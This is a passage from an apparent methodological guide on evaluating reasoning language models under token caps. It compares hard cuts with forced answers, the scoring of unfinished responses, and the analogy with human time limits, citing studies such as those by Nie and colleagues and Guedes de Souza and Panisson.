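2. If the model ends its reasoning before token 7,690, let it write its answer with whatever remains of the 8,000 tokens.
3. If it is still reasoning at token 7,690, pause it and insert the marker that ends the reasoning.
4. Add an answer prompt such as "Final Answer:" and let the model generate up to 300 more tokens.
5. Extract a whole number from 0 to 999 by a rule chosen in advance. If there isn't one, record that the model gave no valid answer.
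6. Mark the response as forced, so that readers can see how much of the score comes from interrupted reasoning.

A pilot can show how large the reserve should be. In their main set-up, Nie and colleagues allowed 128 tokens for the answer on the school problems and 256 on MATH-500. A model that normally writes out a full solution after its reasoning may need either more tokens or a prompt that leads straight to the number. The reserve shouldn't be much larger than necessary, because the model may use the extra space to keep reasoning.

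Nie and colleagues' results give some idea of how much forced answers help. They compared two procedures that first tried to answer each problem directly and switched to the reasoning mode if that attempt ran out of tokens. If the reasoning was also unfinished, the first procedure left it as it was, while the second passed it back to the model in the direct mode, with a separate allowance for the answer. On MATH-500, the second procedure scored 12.2 percentage points higher with 2,048 reasoning tokens, when about 91% of reasoning traces were unfinished. It scored 2.2 points higher with 4,096 tokens, when about 55% were unfinished.

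Some of that gain may come from the extra answer tokens, since the two procedures had different total token allowances. Sun, Wang and colleagues also found in their study of 30 models that forced answers scored better than hard cuts.

An evaluator could instead state the limit in the prompt and rely on the model to keep within it. Muennighoff and colleagues tested this and found that models often exceeded the limit. Budget forcing kept to the limit in every run because the software counted the tokens. A stated limit can still be useful for testing whether models adapt to a budget, but the evaluator also needs a hard cut or a forced answer to ensure that no response exceeds the cap.

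### Cutting one trace at several lengths

To see how accuracy changes with the cap, an evaluator can let a model reason once with a high token limit and save the full trace. The evaluator then cuts copies of the trace at several lengths, ends the reasoning in each copy and has the model answer from each one.

Suppose a trace is 16,000 tokens long and the evaluator cuts it at 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, allowing 200 tokens for each answer. The model generates 17,000 tokens in total, whereas five separate runs to the same lengths would generate 32,000, including answers. The saving in compute is somewhat smaller than this suggests, because the model has to process each shortened trace again before it answers. When plotting results, the evaluator should add the answer tokens to each length, so that the first point represents a cap of about 1,200 tokens, not 1,000.

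This method also makes the points easier to compare. If the model gives a wrong answer after 4,000 tokens and the right one after 8,000, the reasoning in between probably made the difference. With separate runs, the model might have taken a better approach the second time. But a single trace that starts badly can lower the score at every length, so the evaluator should collect several traces per question if the model's output varies between runs.

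The main limitation is that the model wrote the trace with no reason to hurry. The results show how soon it can give a correct answer when reasoning at its usual pace. A model that knew it had only 1,000 tokens might have skipped its checks or tried a shorter method.

### What an evaluator can do with a closed model

Forced answers and trace cutting both require software that can count the model's own reasoning tokens as they appear, or save them, and then insert text at a chosen point. This is straightforward with an open model on the evaluator's own computers. But OpenAI doesn't return the text of the reasoning, and Anthropic hides it by default on Claude 5 and later models, with a summary available on request. A summary isn't enough, because the evaluator can't tell where token 7,690 falls in it or restart the model from there.

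OpenAI lets GPT-6.1 Sol use hidden reasoning from earlier calls in the same conversation. An evaluator could try letting the first call reach its cap and then asking for an immediate answer in a second call, after first checking that the second call can use interrupted reasoning. GPT-6.1 Sol's reasoning also can't be turned off, so the model might keep working on the problem in the second call, and those tokens would have to count toward the cap.

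With older Gemini models, an evaluator can combine a thinking budget with a larger limit on total output, which leaves some room for the answer. For current closed models, the hard cut is usually the only strict option. The evaluator can still apply lower caps to the saved records, as with a pilot run, if the usage reports are accurate.

A comparison between open and closed models should enforce the cap the same way for both. Forcing answers from only the open models lets them earn marks from unfinished reasoning, which the closed models mostly can't do under a hard cut. The fairer choice is to apply a hard cut to every model and report the open models' forced-answer scores separately.

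| Method | Access needed | Strict limit? | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cut | Ordinary access | Yes, if the limit counts hidden reasoning | Long reasoning may leave no room for an answer |
| Forced answer | The model's token stream | Yes, if the cap includes the answer reserve | The model has to answer from reasoning it hasn't finished |
| One trace cut at several lengths | The model's token stream | Yes, at each length | The model reasons as if it had plenty of tokens |
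| Limit stated in the prompt | Ordinary access | No | Models often overshoot the number |
| Thinking budget | Ordinary access, older Claude and Gemini models only | A target for Claude, an upper limit for Gemini | It doesn't limit the answer |
| Effort setting | Ordinary access, models that offer it | No | The same level means different amounts of reasoning on different models |

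## Scoring answers that the cap cuts off

With a hard cut, evaluators usually mark an unfinished response wrong, as *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory* did at its cap of 8,192 tokens. Unfinished responses then add nothing to the score, and Nie and colleagues' formula becomes:

capped accuracy = share finished × accuracy among finished responses

Suppose that Model A finishes 60 of 100 questions within the cap and gets 90% of those right. Its capped accuracy is 0.60 × 0.90, or 54%. Model B finishes 90 of the questions and gets 60% of those right, so its capped accuracy is also 54%.

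A higher cap could help Model A much more than Model B. If the finished answers stay the same, Model A could reach at most 94%, because the cap cut off 40 of its answers, while Model B could reach at most 64%. Model A mostly loses marks by running out of tokens and Model B by giving wrong answers, but a reader who sees only "54%" for each can't see that difference.

*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* reports a real pair much like this. The researchers ran ten open models on 1,387 competition maths problems, ten times each, with a cap of 4,096 tokens and the models' separate thinking mode turned off.

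| Model | Right | Wrong | Unfinished | Accuracy among finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 88.2% | 2.1% | 9.7% | 97.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 87.3% | 11.7% | 0.9% | 88.2% |

The capped accuracies of Qwen3 14B and Qwen3.5 9B differ by less than one percentage point. Qwen3 14B finished nearly all its answers within the cap, so a higher cap could have raised its accuracy to at most 88.3%, compared with 97.9% for Qwen3.5 9B.

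### Right, wrong or still running

*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* analyses results that include cut-off answers with competing risks, a method from medical statistics for cases where a patient can have one of several outcomes and the first to happen rules out the others. Here the two outcomes are finishing with a right answer and finishing with a wrong one, and tokens take the place of time. A response that reaches the cap is still running and has had neither outcome.

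One of the problems asks for the smallest odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1, which is 97. In one run, Qwen3-8B gave the right answer after 1,478 tokens. In another it made a slip in a division, rejected 97 and answered 353 after 3,032 tokens. In a third it was still testing small primes when it reached the cap of 4,096. The scores for these three runs depend on where the evaluator puts the cap:

| Cap | Right | Wrong | Still running | Capped accuracy | Accuracy among finished |
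|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0% | – |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 33% | 100% |
| 3,500 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 33% | 50% |

With thousands of runs, these counts form three curves that add up to 100% at every number of tokens. The curve for responses that have finished with a right answer shows the capped accuracy at every budget up to the cap. This curve never falls as the budget grows, because those responses stay right, but accuracy among finished responses can fall, as it does in the table.

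The method's score also depends on how quickly the unfinished responses end. Suppose the evaluator raises Model A's cap by 1,000 tokens, and of its 40 unfinished responses, 4 now finish with the right answer and 6 with a wrong one. Capped accuracy rises from 54% to 58%, but accuracy among finished responses drops from 90% to 83% (58 of 70). The model hasn't become worse at maths. Accuracy among finished responses drops because the newly finished ones took longest and are wrong more often.

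This seems to happen with real models. For all ten, the estimated rate at which responses still running ended in a correct answer rose early and then declined. For several, including Gemma4-31B, the rate of wrong answers eventually exceeded it. Beyond that point, extra tokens add more wrong answers than correct ones.

An evaluator who uses the same cap for every response can draw the three curves by counting. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to predict the curves for new questions. At the full 4,096 tokens, its average predictions were close to the observed share of right answers, but too low for wrong answers and too high for unfinished ones. Counts are better for scoring a test that has already been run.

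### Why dropping unfinished answers favours easy questions

An unfinished response is an example of what statisticians call censoring. *Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2017), a survey of methods for predicting when an event will happen, describes cases in which the observation period ends before the event happens. If a patient is still alive at the end of a five-year study, the researchers know that the patient will live more than five years, but not how much more. Likewise, a response that reaches a cap of 4,096 tokens would have been longer, but the evaluator doesn't know how much longer or whether its answer would have been right.

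Leaving out cut-off responses, on the grounds that nobody knows how they would have ended, removes more hard questions than easy ones, because hard questions usually take more tokens. Suppose Model A's test had 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones. The model finished 48 of the easy questions and got 46 right, and finished 12 of the hard ones and got 8 right. The totals are the same as before, 60 finished and 54 right. But easy questions make up 80% of the finished responses and only half of the test, so the 90% score mostly reflects how the model does on easy questions.

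Weighting the two halves equally would lower the figure to about 81%. That is probably still too high, because the 12 hard questions the model finished are likely to be among the easier hard ones.

*Retrieved but not ranked* (2026) reports a pilot in which, in one condition, a model got 82.9% of its complete answers right but only 63.6% of all its answers. The cap also cut off 50% to 53% of answers when the prompt included extra context but only 38.6% when it didn't, so leaving out unfinished answers would have removed a larger share from one side of the comparison than from the other. The researchers discarded the pilot. Raising the cap in steps reduced the unfinished share from 80% to 50% and then 31%, and they suspected that the remaining cut-offs were due at least as much to hard problems as to the size of the cap.

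The choice of scoring rule matters more on some tests than on others. With a cap of 32,768 tokens, *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found that each of eight models left less than 1% of MATH-500 responses unfinished. On AIME questions, the four reasoning models left between 6.8% and 11.4% unfinished. Dropping unfinished responses could therefore change an AIME score by several points but would barely affect a MATH-500 score.

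The opposite mistake is to count a response as finished because a scoring program found an answer in it. In another part of *Retrieved but not ranked*, a model acting as a judge hit its cap in 63.3% of 2,000 responses, yet the program extracted a verdict from them without any error. The evaluator has to use the stop reason to tell whether a response finished. Technical failures also need a separate label, because a dropped connection has nothing to do with how long the model reasons. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) records responses that use up all 32,768 tokens as "budget-exhausted" and keeps them apart from requests that returned nothing.

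*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training models, advises evaluators to raise the limit and measure again if the cap cuts off a meaningful share of responses. This is good advice for testing what a model can do with enough tokens. But when the cap stands in for an exam's time limit, running out of tokens is part of the result, and the unfinished responses should stay in the total.

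### Rankings that change with the cap

In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026) tested how much model rankings depend on the cap and the scoring rule. They ran four open models, Llama 3 8B, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The questions came from GSM8K (1,319 school maths problems), MATH-500 (500 competition problems) and GPQA-Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions with four options each). Each model answered every question under seven caps, doubling from 64 to 4,096 tokens, for a total of 56,476 runs.

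They scored the results in three ways:

- **All questions:** an unfinished response counts as wrong.
- **Each model's finished questions:** every model has its own set, and the cap removes the rest.
- **Questions that all four models finished:** the models face the same set, but it can be small.

With every question included, the top model changed on all three tests. The table shows the top two on GSM8K and GPQA.

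| Test | Cap | Highest score | Second | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 256 | Llama 3.3 70B, 62.4% | gpt-oss-20b, 48.6% | Yes |
| GSM8K | 512 | gpt-oss-20b, 79.2% | Llama 3.3 70B, 76.6% | No |
| GSM8K | 1,024 | gpt-oss-20b, 92.3% | Qwen3 32B, 80.2% | Yes |
| GSM8K | 4,096 | gpt-oss-20b, 94.9% | Qwen3 32B, 91.7% | Yes |
| GPQA | 256 | Llama 3 8B, 7.1% | Llama 3.3 70B, 4.5% | No |
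| GPQA | 512 | Llama 3 8B, 21.2% | Llama 3.3 70B, 13.6% | Yes |
| GPQA | 1,024 | Llama 3.3 70B, 40.9% | gpt-oss-20b, 27.8% | Yes |
| GPQA | 4,096 | gpt-oss-20b, 51.0% | Llama 3.3 70B, 50.0% | No |

The GSM8K reversal is convincing. Llama 3.3 70B led by 14 points at 256 tokens and came third at 4,096, while Qwen3 32B rose from last place, with 7.7%, to second. Model size might explain some of the reversals, but they can't simply be due to bigger models needing more tokens, because at the shorter caps the smallest model led GPQA and the largest led GSM8K.

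At 512 tokens, even the leading model scored lower on GPQA than random guessing would, which is about 25% with four options. At that cap, the test mainly measured whether a model could give an answer before it was cut off. Forcing an answer from every unfinished response would probably have raised all the scores and might have changed the models' ranking.

Even with a cap of 4,096 tokens, Qwen3 32B did not finish 59.7% of the GPQA questions, while Llama 3.3 70B did not finish 0.5%. Qwen's long reasoning was therefore the reason most of the excluded questions were left out of the shared set, which kept only 71 of the original 198. On those 71, gpt-oss-20b scored 85.9% and Qwen scored 64.8%. Because gpt-oss-20b scored only 51.0% on the full test, the shared set must have been far easier. The comparison is fair for these easier questions but may not hold for the rest.

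On MATH-500, the top-ranked model depended on whether unfinished answers were included in the score. With all questions included and a cap of 4,096 tokens, gpt-oss-20b came first with 70.8% and Llama 3.3 70B second with 67.1%, a difference small enough to be chance. On the questions that all four models finished, Qwen3 32B came first with 86.7%. Guedes de Souza and Panisson attribute gpt-oss-20b's lead to its higher completion rate, not better reasoning. They consider both rankings legitimate, since the first compares how often the models answer correctly within the cap and the second how often they are right when they finish. The ranking with all questions included suits an evaluator who wants to imitate a timed exam.

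The study's finding of "overthinking" is doubtful. Guedes de Souza and Panisson use the term for 1,193 cases in which a model gave a right answer under a low cap and a wrong one under a higher cap, with both responses finished. But the prompts didn't mention the cap, and the researchers had turned off random sampling, so a response that ended by itself within 512 tokens should have been the same under a cap of 1,024. More likely, the same request didn't always produce the same text. Llama 3 8B, which ran on three providers' services, accounted for 712 of the cases. Applying the lower caps to saved records, as with a pilot run, avoids this noise.

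The study's largest cap was also low, at 4,096 tokens. That is a quarter of the published limit for HealthBench and far less than current reasoning models use on hard problems. The study tested four models, too few to show how common such reversals are. GPQA had 198 questions, so the one-point gap at 4,096 tokens is a difference of two questions. The researchers left out dedicated reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 because a limit on output might not restrict their hidden reasoning.

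### Responses that don't finish

A higher cap helps only if the unfinished responses would reach an answer with more tokens. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on the output of a larger one, many may not. In *Token Budget Saturation*, Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026) gave this model 200 AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 and stopped each response at 10,000 tokens.

The model finished 113 of the 200 responses, after about 4,100 tokens on average, and got 109 of those (96.5%) right. It left 87 unfinished, and 10 of those (11.5%) counted as right because the scoring program found the correct number in the text. The reported accuracy was 59.5%, but marking every unfinished response wrong would lower it to 54.5%.

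On the hardest problems, numbers 11 to 15 of each exam, all 18 finished responses were right and none of the 41 unfinished ones were. On 30 problems from 2025, released after the model's training data ended, all 11 finished responses were right and all 19 unfinished ones were wrong. In both groups, accuracy under the cap therefore equaled the share of responses that finished.

Oladri and colleagues conclude that more tokens would not have helped with the unfinished responses because the model was stuck, but their evidence doesn't establish this. The 11.5% is the accuracy of whatever numbers the program found in incomplete working, which doesn't show how the working would have ended. The cap was also low for such problems. Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, used 13,733 tokens on average on the 2025 exam. Because 87 responses were unfinished, the model's accuracy with unlimited tokens could in principle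 be anywhere from 54.5% to 98%.

The test settings probably made loops more common as well. The researchers had the model always choose the most likely next token, which DeepSeek advises against because it can cause repetition. When they reran the same 200 problems for a second experiment, the model finished 62.0% of its responses instead of 56.5%. Accuracy was again much higher among finished responses (90.3%) than among the others (6.6%), though the exact figures differed from the first run.

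*Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) offers some support for this. It tested another distilled model on 50 problems from MATH-500. The model finished 22 in under 750 tokens, while 11 responses ran past 4,000, and most of those were still unfinished at 4,096. If a model's response lengths split like this, moderate changes to the cap have little effect on its score.

Oladri and colleagues also ended the model's thinking early, by the forced-answer method. On samples of 200 problems each from GSM8K and MATH-500, the model needed only 256 thinking tokens to reach at least 95% of its accuracy without a thinking limit. By contrast, Nie and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode scored 18.0% on GSM8K under a hard cut at 256 tokens. The two studies used different models and different rules. Oladri and colleagues limited only the thinking, so the model could go on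 writing until the total reached 10,000 tokens, and it may well have continued to work out the problem in its answer. Their result is therefore weak evidence of what the model can do with 256 tokens in all.

### When cut-off reasoning scores below no reasoning

Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) report in *Broken Chains* that a model can do worse with part of its reasoning than with none. They tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 on AIME problems. For each model and each style of working, they measured how many tokens the model used without a limit, then capped it at 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of that number.

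At the 50% budget, DeepSeek scored 17% when it reasoned in the usual way and 53% when the prompt told it to answer directly. At 30%, the scores were 7% and 47%. At the 10% budget, Gemini scored 17% with reasoning and 67% without. Grok, by contrast, still scored 83% with its reasoning limited to 10%. The scores all look like fractions of 30 questions, so one question would be worth more than three points, but the gaps for DeepSeek and Gemini are much larger.

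Su and colleagues suggest that incomplete reasoning misleads the models, but a simpler explanation is that the cap stopped many responses before they reached an answer. They describe a token limit but no separate step for extracting a final answer from unfinished reasoning. Without that step, unfinished reasoning scores zero however well it was going, while a short direct answer fits within the cap and can still be scored. Nie and colleagues found the same advantage for direct answers at small caps.

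The budgets are also hard to compare. Each is a percentage of the model's natural length in that style, so 50% may be thousands of tokens for a long piece of reasoning and very few for a direct answer. An AIME answer has at most three digits, so if Gemini's direct answers had contained only the number, a 10% budget would scarcely have left room for it. They probably included some working. Su and colleagues don't report checking whether the limit covered Grok's hidden reasoning, and such a limit didn't constrain a different Grok model in the pilot for *Wrong and More Confident*. If the same happened with Grok 4.1, its 83% isn't a score at 10% of its usual reasoning.

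Testing whether partial reasoning misleads a model requires letting the model answer from it. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) did this in *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* with seven reasoning models on five multiple-choice tests. They cut saved traces at several lengths and asked each model to answer immediately. If a response had already finished before the cut, they kept its original answer.

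| Reasoning tokens allowed | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 53.4% |
| 500 | 65.5% |
| 1,000 | 70.1% |
| 1,500 | 71.7% |
| 4,000 | 75.0% |
| Full run | 76.9% |

On average, then, some reasoning was much better than none. These figures mix finished and unfinished responses, so part of the gain comes from models that finished. In a separate, more direct test of the unfinished reasoning, Wang, Xue and colleagues had another model, GPT-6 Luna, answer each question alone and then again after reading a passage of the reasoning. When the passage came from the first tenth, 10.2% of its answers changed from wrong to right and 7.4% from right to wrong. When it came from the halfway point, the figures were 17.5% and 6.3%.

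So incomplete reasoning sometimes misleads a model, particularly early on, but it helps more often. All of this evidence comes from multiple-choice tests, where a model can use half-finished working to rule out options. Half a calculation may be useless on an AIME problem, and *Broken Chains* could still be right about some models on problems like that.

### Choosing between a hard cut and a forced answer

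A hard cut suits an evaluator who wants to know how often a model delivers a complete answer within the cap. Zero is the right mark for an unfinished response if it would be useless to the person using the model. The GPQA results show the drawback of this rule. When the cap is small compared with the model's usual length, the score mostly reflects how briefly the model writes, and a model that has nearly solved a problem gets the same mark as one that hasn't started solving it.

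Forcing an answer is useful when an evaluator wants to know how much the model has worked out by a given point. It makes the most difference when the model has already found the answer and is still checking it, and can't do much if the model is stuck in a loop and hasn't found an answer. The AIME results for DeepSeek's distilled model suggest that few of its unfinished responses had reached the right answer.

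The test format also matters, because forced answers include guesses. Suppose Model A can only guess on its 40 unfinished questions. If each has four options, it would get about 10 right, and its score would rise from 54% to about 64%. On AIME questions, which have 1,000 possible answers, the same 40 guesses would most likely add nothing. Model B has only 10 unfinished questions, so guessing would add two or three points on the multiple-choice test. The forced-answer rule would therefore put Model A clearly ahead, partly because it left more questions unfinished.

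Forced scores also depend on which model gives the answer. Wang, Xue and colleagues compared the reasoning models' own forced answers with those of Jev, a small model that only picks among given options. On questions that the 1,500-token cap had cut off, Jev was right 8.6 percentage points more often, even though it usually saw only the last 1,000 tokens of the reasoning. Jev also scored 68.0% on the tests with no reasoning to read, compared with 53.4% for the reasoning models. A company might reasonably use such a pair of models to save money, but a test of the reasoning model should score that model's own answer, and the evaluator should fix the wording of the final request in advance.

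Forcing an answer at the cap keeps every question in the total, but the loss from stopping early still fell mainly on hard questions. On the easy part of SuperGPQA, a test covering many graduate subjects, answers forced at 1,500 tokens scored 67.5%, compared with 69.1% for full runs. On the hard part, they scored 45.4%, compared with 61.0%.

Whichever rule the evaluator chooses, an extra run in which the model answers directly under the same cap is useful. If the direct answers score higher, as they did for DeepSeek and Gemini in *Broken Chains*, the capped score for reasoning underestimates what the model can do with that many tokens. With an open model, the evaluator can also get scores with and without forced answers from one run, by recording what the model delivers by the cap, then going back to the point where the answer reserve begins and forcing an answer from each response that was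 still reasoning there.

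## Whether a capped model resembles a person short of time

A student with ten minutes left and six AIME problems untouched must decide whether to check the last answer or start a new problem, and whether to drop a geometry problem that looked promising an hour ago. Sun, Wang and colleagues assume that a model short of tokens is in a similar position when they treat capped accuracy as performance under a time constraint.

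### What people do when time is short

"Given more time, people generally do better," according to *Benchmarking the speed–accuracy tradeoff in object recognition by humans and neural networks*, which outlines a common model of quick decisions. In this model, a person gathers evidence for each possible answer and responds when the evidence for one reaches a threshold. Someone in a hurry can lower the threshold to answer faster, but makes more mistakes as a result.

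People short of time also change how they work on longer problems. In experiments with syllogisms, people who had to answer quickly relied more on whether the conclusion sounded believable and less on whether it followed from the premises.

Heavily speeded aptitude tests encourage guessing. If wrong answers aren't penalized, a candidate who is running out of time can fill in the remaining answers at random. Some candidates start guessing earlier, on any question that looks long, so that they reach more of the easy ones.

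Psychologists give Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people choose the missing piece of a visual pattern, both with and without a time limit. People who score well on one version tend to score well on the other, but not always. The puzzles generally get harder towards the end, and under a time limit a slow, careful person may never reach some that they could have solved.

People can hurry, skip questions and guess because they know the time limit and can see a clock. A model doesn't adjust in these ways to a cap it hasn't been told about. Apart from random variation, it writes the same text as it would without a cap, until the software stops it. It is like a student who expects three hours for an exam but has the paper collected after one.

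Pressure changes how a person or model works, while interruption only ends the work. Both lower scores, so a drop in accuracy under a cap isn't evidence of pressure. Forcing an answer at the cap produces something like a last-minute guess, but this is still interruption because the evaluator's software determines when the model guesses.

### Human seconds and model tokens

The best evidence for the analogy comes from *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers at MIT and elsewhere gave people and reasoning models the same problems, of seven kinds. They timed the people to the millisecond and counted the models' reasoning tokens. Michalowski explains in *The cost of thinking* that they didn't time the models because processing time depends heavily on the hardware, which is also why evaluators cap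 tokens.

The main correlations in Hu and Wang's *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) are for DeepSeek-R1. Within a single kind of problem, the average correlation between human time and model tokens was 0.57, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Across the seven kinds of problem, it was 0.97. Arithmetic took the least time and the fewest tokens, and the ARC puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids, took the most of both.

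The correlation of 0.97 is striking, but it rests on only seven points. For a test made up of one kind of problem, such as the AIME, the correlation of 0.57 is more relevant, and it means that human times account for roughly a third of the variation in token counts.

Long questions take people longer to read and might also make models write more, so human response time and model output length could correlate even if the reasoning isn't alike. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) checked for this on problems that ask for the best explanation of some facts. Question length correlated strongly with human response time (0.67). After the researchers removed the effect of question length from both measures, a clear correlation remained for gpt-oss-120b, so reading time can't be the whole explanation.

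It is more doubtful whether the models need the tokens they use. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) varied the length of gpt-oss-120b's reasoning on six of the tasks, and in one condition removed it altogether. Accuracy barely changed on five of the six. The researchers suggest that models write more on hard problems because their training data paired hard problems with long solutions.

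If a model would have been right without a token limit, running short of tokens only prevents it from finishing. But this result probably doesn't carry over to harder tests, such as the hard part of SuperGPQA, where models lost many marks when forced to answer early.

Vankov and colleagues also found that gpt-oss-120b used about as many tokens to add one-digit numbers as it did to add two-digit numbers, although people took longer on the two-digit ones. In Hu and Wang's larger set of arithmetic problems, the harder version took more tokens than the easier one in 47 of 48 comparisons. Many of those differences were small, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

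### What a correlation over problems leaves out

If the problems that take people longest also take a model the most tokens, as the correlation suggests, a token cap will tend to cut off the same problems that people would leave unfinished under a time limit.

A match between the time people take on problems and the tokens a model uses doesn't show what either would do under a limit. Suppose they match perfectly, with one problem taking a person 2 minutes and a model 2,000 tokens, and another taking 10 minutes and 10,000 tokens. With a limit of 5 minutes or 5,000 tokens on the second problem, a person who knows about the limit might try small cases and guess the pattern, while a model that doesn't know about its cap will write the first half of its usual solution.

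Even without a tight limit, people and models seem to differ in when they give up. Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed the data from de Varda and colleagues by comparing different attempts at the same problem. On the ARC puzzles, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, whereas the models' failed attempts were longer than their successful ones.

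Among people's failed attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 edits to the grid and the slowest quarter had 79. Some people evidently stopped early, while others worked hard and still failed. The models' failed attempts contained more phrases such as "wait" and "actually" than their successful attempts of similar length.

Han-yu Wang found a similar but weaker pattern on intuitive reasoning problems. The results on relational reasoning depended on the method of analysis, and each model made only five to eight errors there. Each model tried each problem only once, so the comparison is between different models, not repeated attempts by the same one. Still, the ARC result fits Fan and colleagues' finding that models can spend much of a shared budget on problems they can't solve. These models seem less likely than a student to give up on a hopeless problem and save time for the others.

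Hu and Wang ran two gpt-oss models at low, medium and high effort, and the correlation between token counts and human times hardly changed. They conclude that training largely fixes how a model divides its tokens among problems. The test is weak because the effort setting had little effect on the number of tokens used, especially in arithmetic. But if their conclusion is right, it weakens the analogy with a timed exam, because a student who is short of time divides it among problems differently than one who has plenty.

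The correlation between token counts and human times also depends on how a model learned to reason. Hu and Wang cite earlier work in which the correlation averaged 0.64 for models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and was 0.34 for models trained to copy the reasoning of those models. Many small open models were trained the second way, so the case for treating their tokens as human time is weaker.

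### Asking a model to hurry

A direct test of the analogy is to put a model under pressure and see whether it works differently. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) did this with wording alone, without setting a limit or giving a number. They gave six open models 2,017 questions with a normal prompt, and again with an added sentence from a user in a hurry, such as a request for a quick answer.

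The models used 10.6% fewer tokens on average on easy science questions, 8.4% fewer on school maths and 5.5% fewer on GPQA. Accuracy stayed nearly the same on the two easier tests and rose for five of the six models on GPQA.

Wang, Bai and colleagues call this "temporal empathy" and suggest that the models deliberately cut less on harder questions. A simpler reading is that "quickly" works as a request to be brief. The reductions were also too small to help much under a tight cap. On GPQA, a distilled DeepSeek model went from 5,106 tokens to 5,065, which would make almost no difference under a cap of 2,500.

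In a second experiment, the pressure was closer to that of an exam. The model had to find a bomb on a grid of 64 squares before it went off, and the model's reasoning used up the time left. For example, 500 tokens took 5 seconds off the countdown. Before each move, the model was shown the time remaining.

In a task with a bomb on a countdown, Llama-3.3-70B and QwQ-32B wrote less per move as time ran out, and QwQ adapted the most. Token use stayed steady when the researchers replaced the bomb with a treasure and removed the countdown, so the models were probably responding to the clock. Qwen-2.5-72B hardly changed, but its reasoning was already short. The models could adjust between moves because each move came with a new clock reading. A model writing one long answer to an AIME problem usually gets no such updates.

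### Telling a model the number

An evaluator who announces a cap usually states it in tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues found that models often exceed such limits, but seeing the number might still help a model use its tokens better. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, designed a test that separates these effects.

Qwen3-14B answered each question twice, once with an ordinary prompt and once with a prompt that stated a token limit and asked for concise reasoning. Both runs were stopped at the same length. If a run had already finished, its answer was kept. If not, the reasoning was cut off and the option the model rated most probable was taken as its answer. Any difference in accuracy must therefore come from how the model used the same number of tokens.

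Stating a token limit in the prompt shortened typical reasoning by 12% to 17%, but the size of the limit made little difference. On GPQA, the median length was 3,741 tokens with a stated limit of 512 and 3,925 with a stated limit of 16,384. Only 1.9% of responses stayed within the tightest limit. Accuracy at equal lengths changed by between −0.5 and +1.3 percentage points on GPQA. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, only the gain of 2.0 points at 512 tokens was clearly above zero.

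Carlon and colleagues then compared eight instructions with the ordinary prompt on 500 MMLU-Pro questions. The most effective instruction gave no number and asked the model to be concise and reach a usable answer early. It raised accuracy from 59.7% to 63.5% with a limit of 512 tokens, but its one-point gain at 2,048 tokens could have been chance. Telling the model its real token limit worked no better than telling it a different one.

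The instruction to answer early would have made far more difference under a hard cut, where unfinished answers count as wrong. It raised the share of questions that the model finished and got right within 512 tokens from 18.2% to 31.9%. The gain was only 3.8 points when the researchers stopped the model and made it answer, because the ordinary run could often give the right option at that point. Some of this gain came from better use of the tokens, since accuracy was 2.7 points higher even among pairs of runs in which neither had finished.

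So Qwen3-14B could hurry when the prompt asked it to, but it didn't adjust its pace to the size of the limit. A student, by contrast, works differently when given five minutes than when given an hour. Qwen3-14B is an open model of modest size, and larger or newer models may do better.

### Limits in seconds

In *Timely Machine*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models more help. Their test, Timely-Eval, includes maths and science questions with a limit in seconds. To set the limit, they timed each model on each question without one, then multiplied that time by 0.75, 1, 2 or 3. The prompt stated the limit, and the model could call a timer to see how much time had passed. Late answers counted as wrong.

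At 0.75, a model has to answer each question in three quarters of its usual time. The table shows how often four models did this, and how often their answers were also correct.

| Model | AIME, on time | AIME, correct | MATH, on time | MATH, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 75.0% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.3% | 30.0% | 34.0% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.0% | 26.7% | 48.0% | 42.0% |
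| TimelyLM-8B | 53.3% | 33.3% | 56.0% | 52.0% |

The first three models were late on about two-thirds of the AIME questions. Some of their other answers were probably on time by luck, because response lengths and server speeds vary between runs. DeepSeek-V3.2 checked the timer on every question and was still usually late on the AIME, so access to a clock wasn't enough to keep it on time. GPT-5.1 checked the timer on only 8% of the MATH questions. The Qwen models' reasoning also got only slightly longer when the limit rose from 0.75 to 3 times their usual time.

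TimelyLM-8B is a version of Qwen3-8B that Ma and colleagues trained to finish within time limits. They trained it first on example solutions written under time limits, then with a reward that was zero for any late answer. It finished many more AIME questions on time than Qwen3-8B did, but its accuracy rose by only 6.6 points, or about two questions if the test had 30. On GPQA, its on-time answers and accuracy both rose by 16 points. Finishing sooner evidently helps little on hard maths problems when the model needs the extra time to solve them.

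These limits are in seconds, so the results don't translate directly into token caps. But for questions that need no other tools, generating tokens takes most of the time, so the failure to speed up is still relevant.

### Training a model to work to a budget

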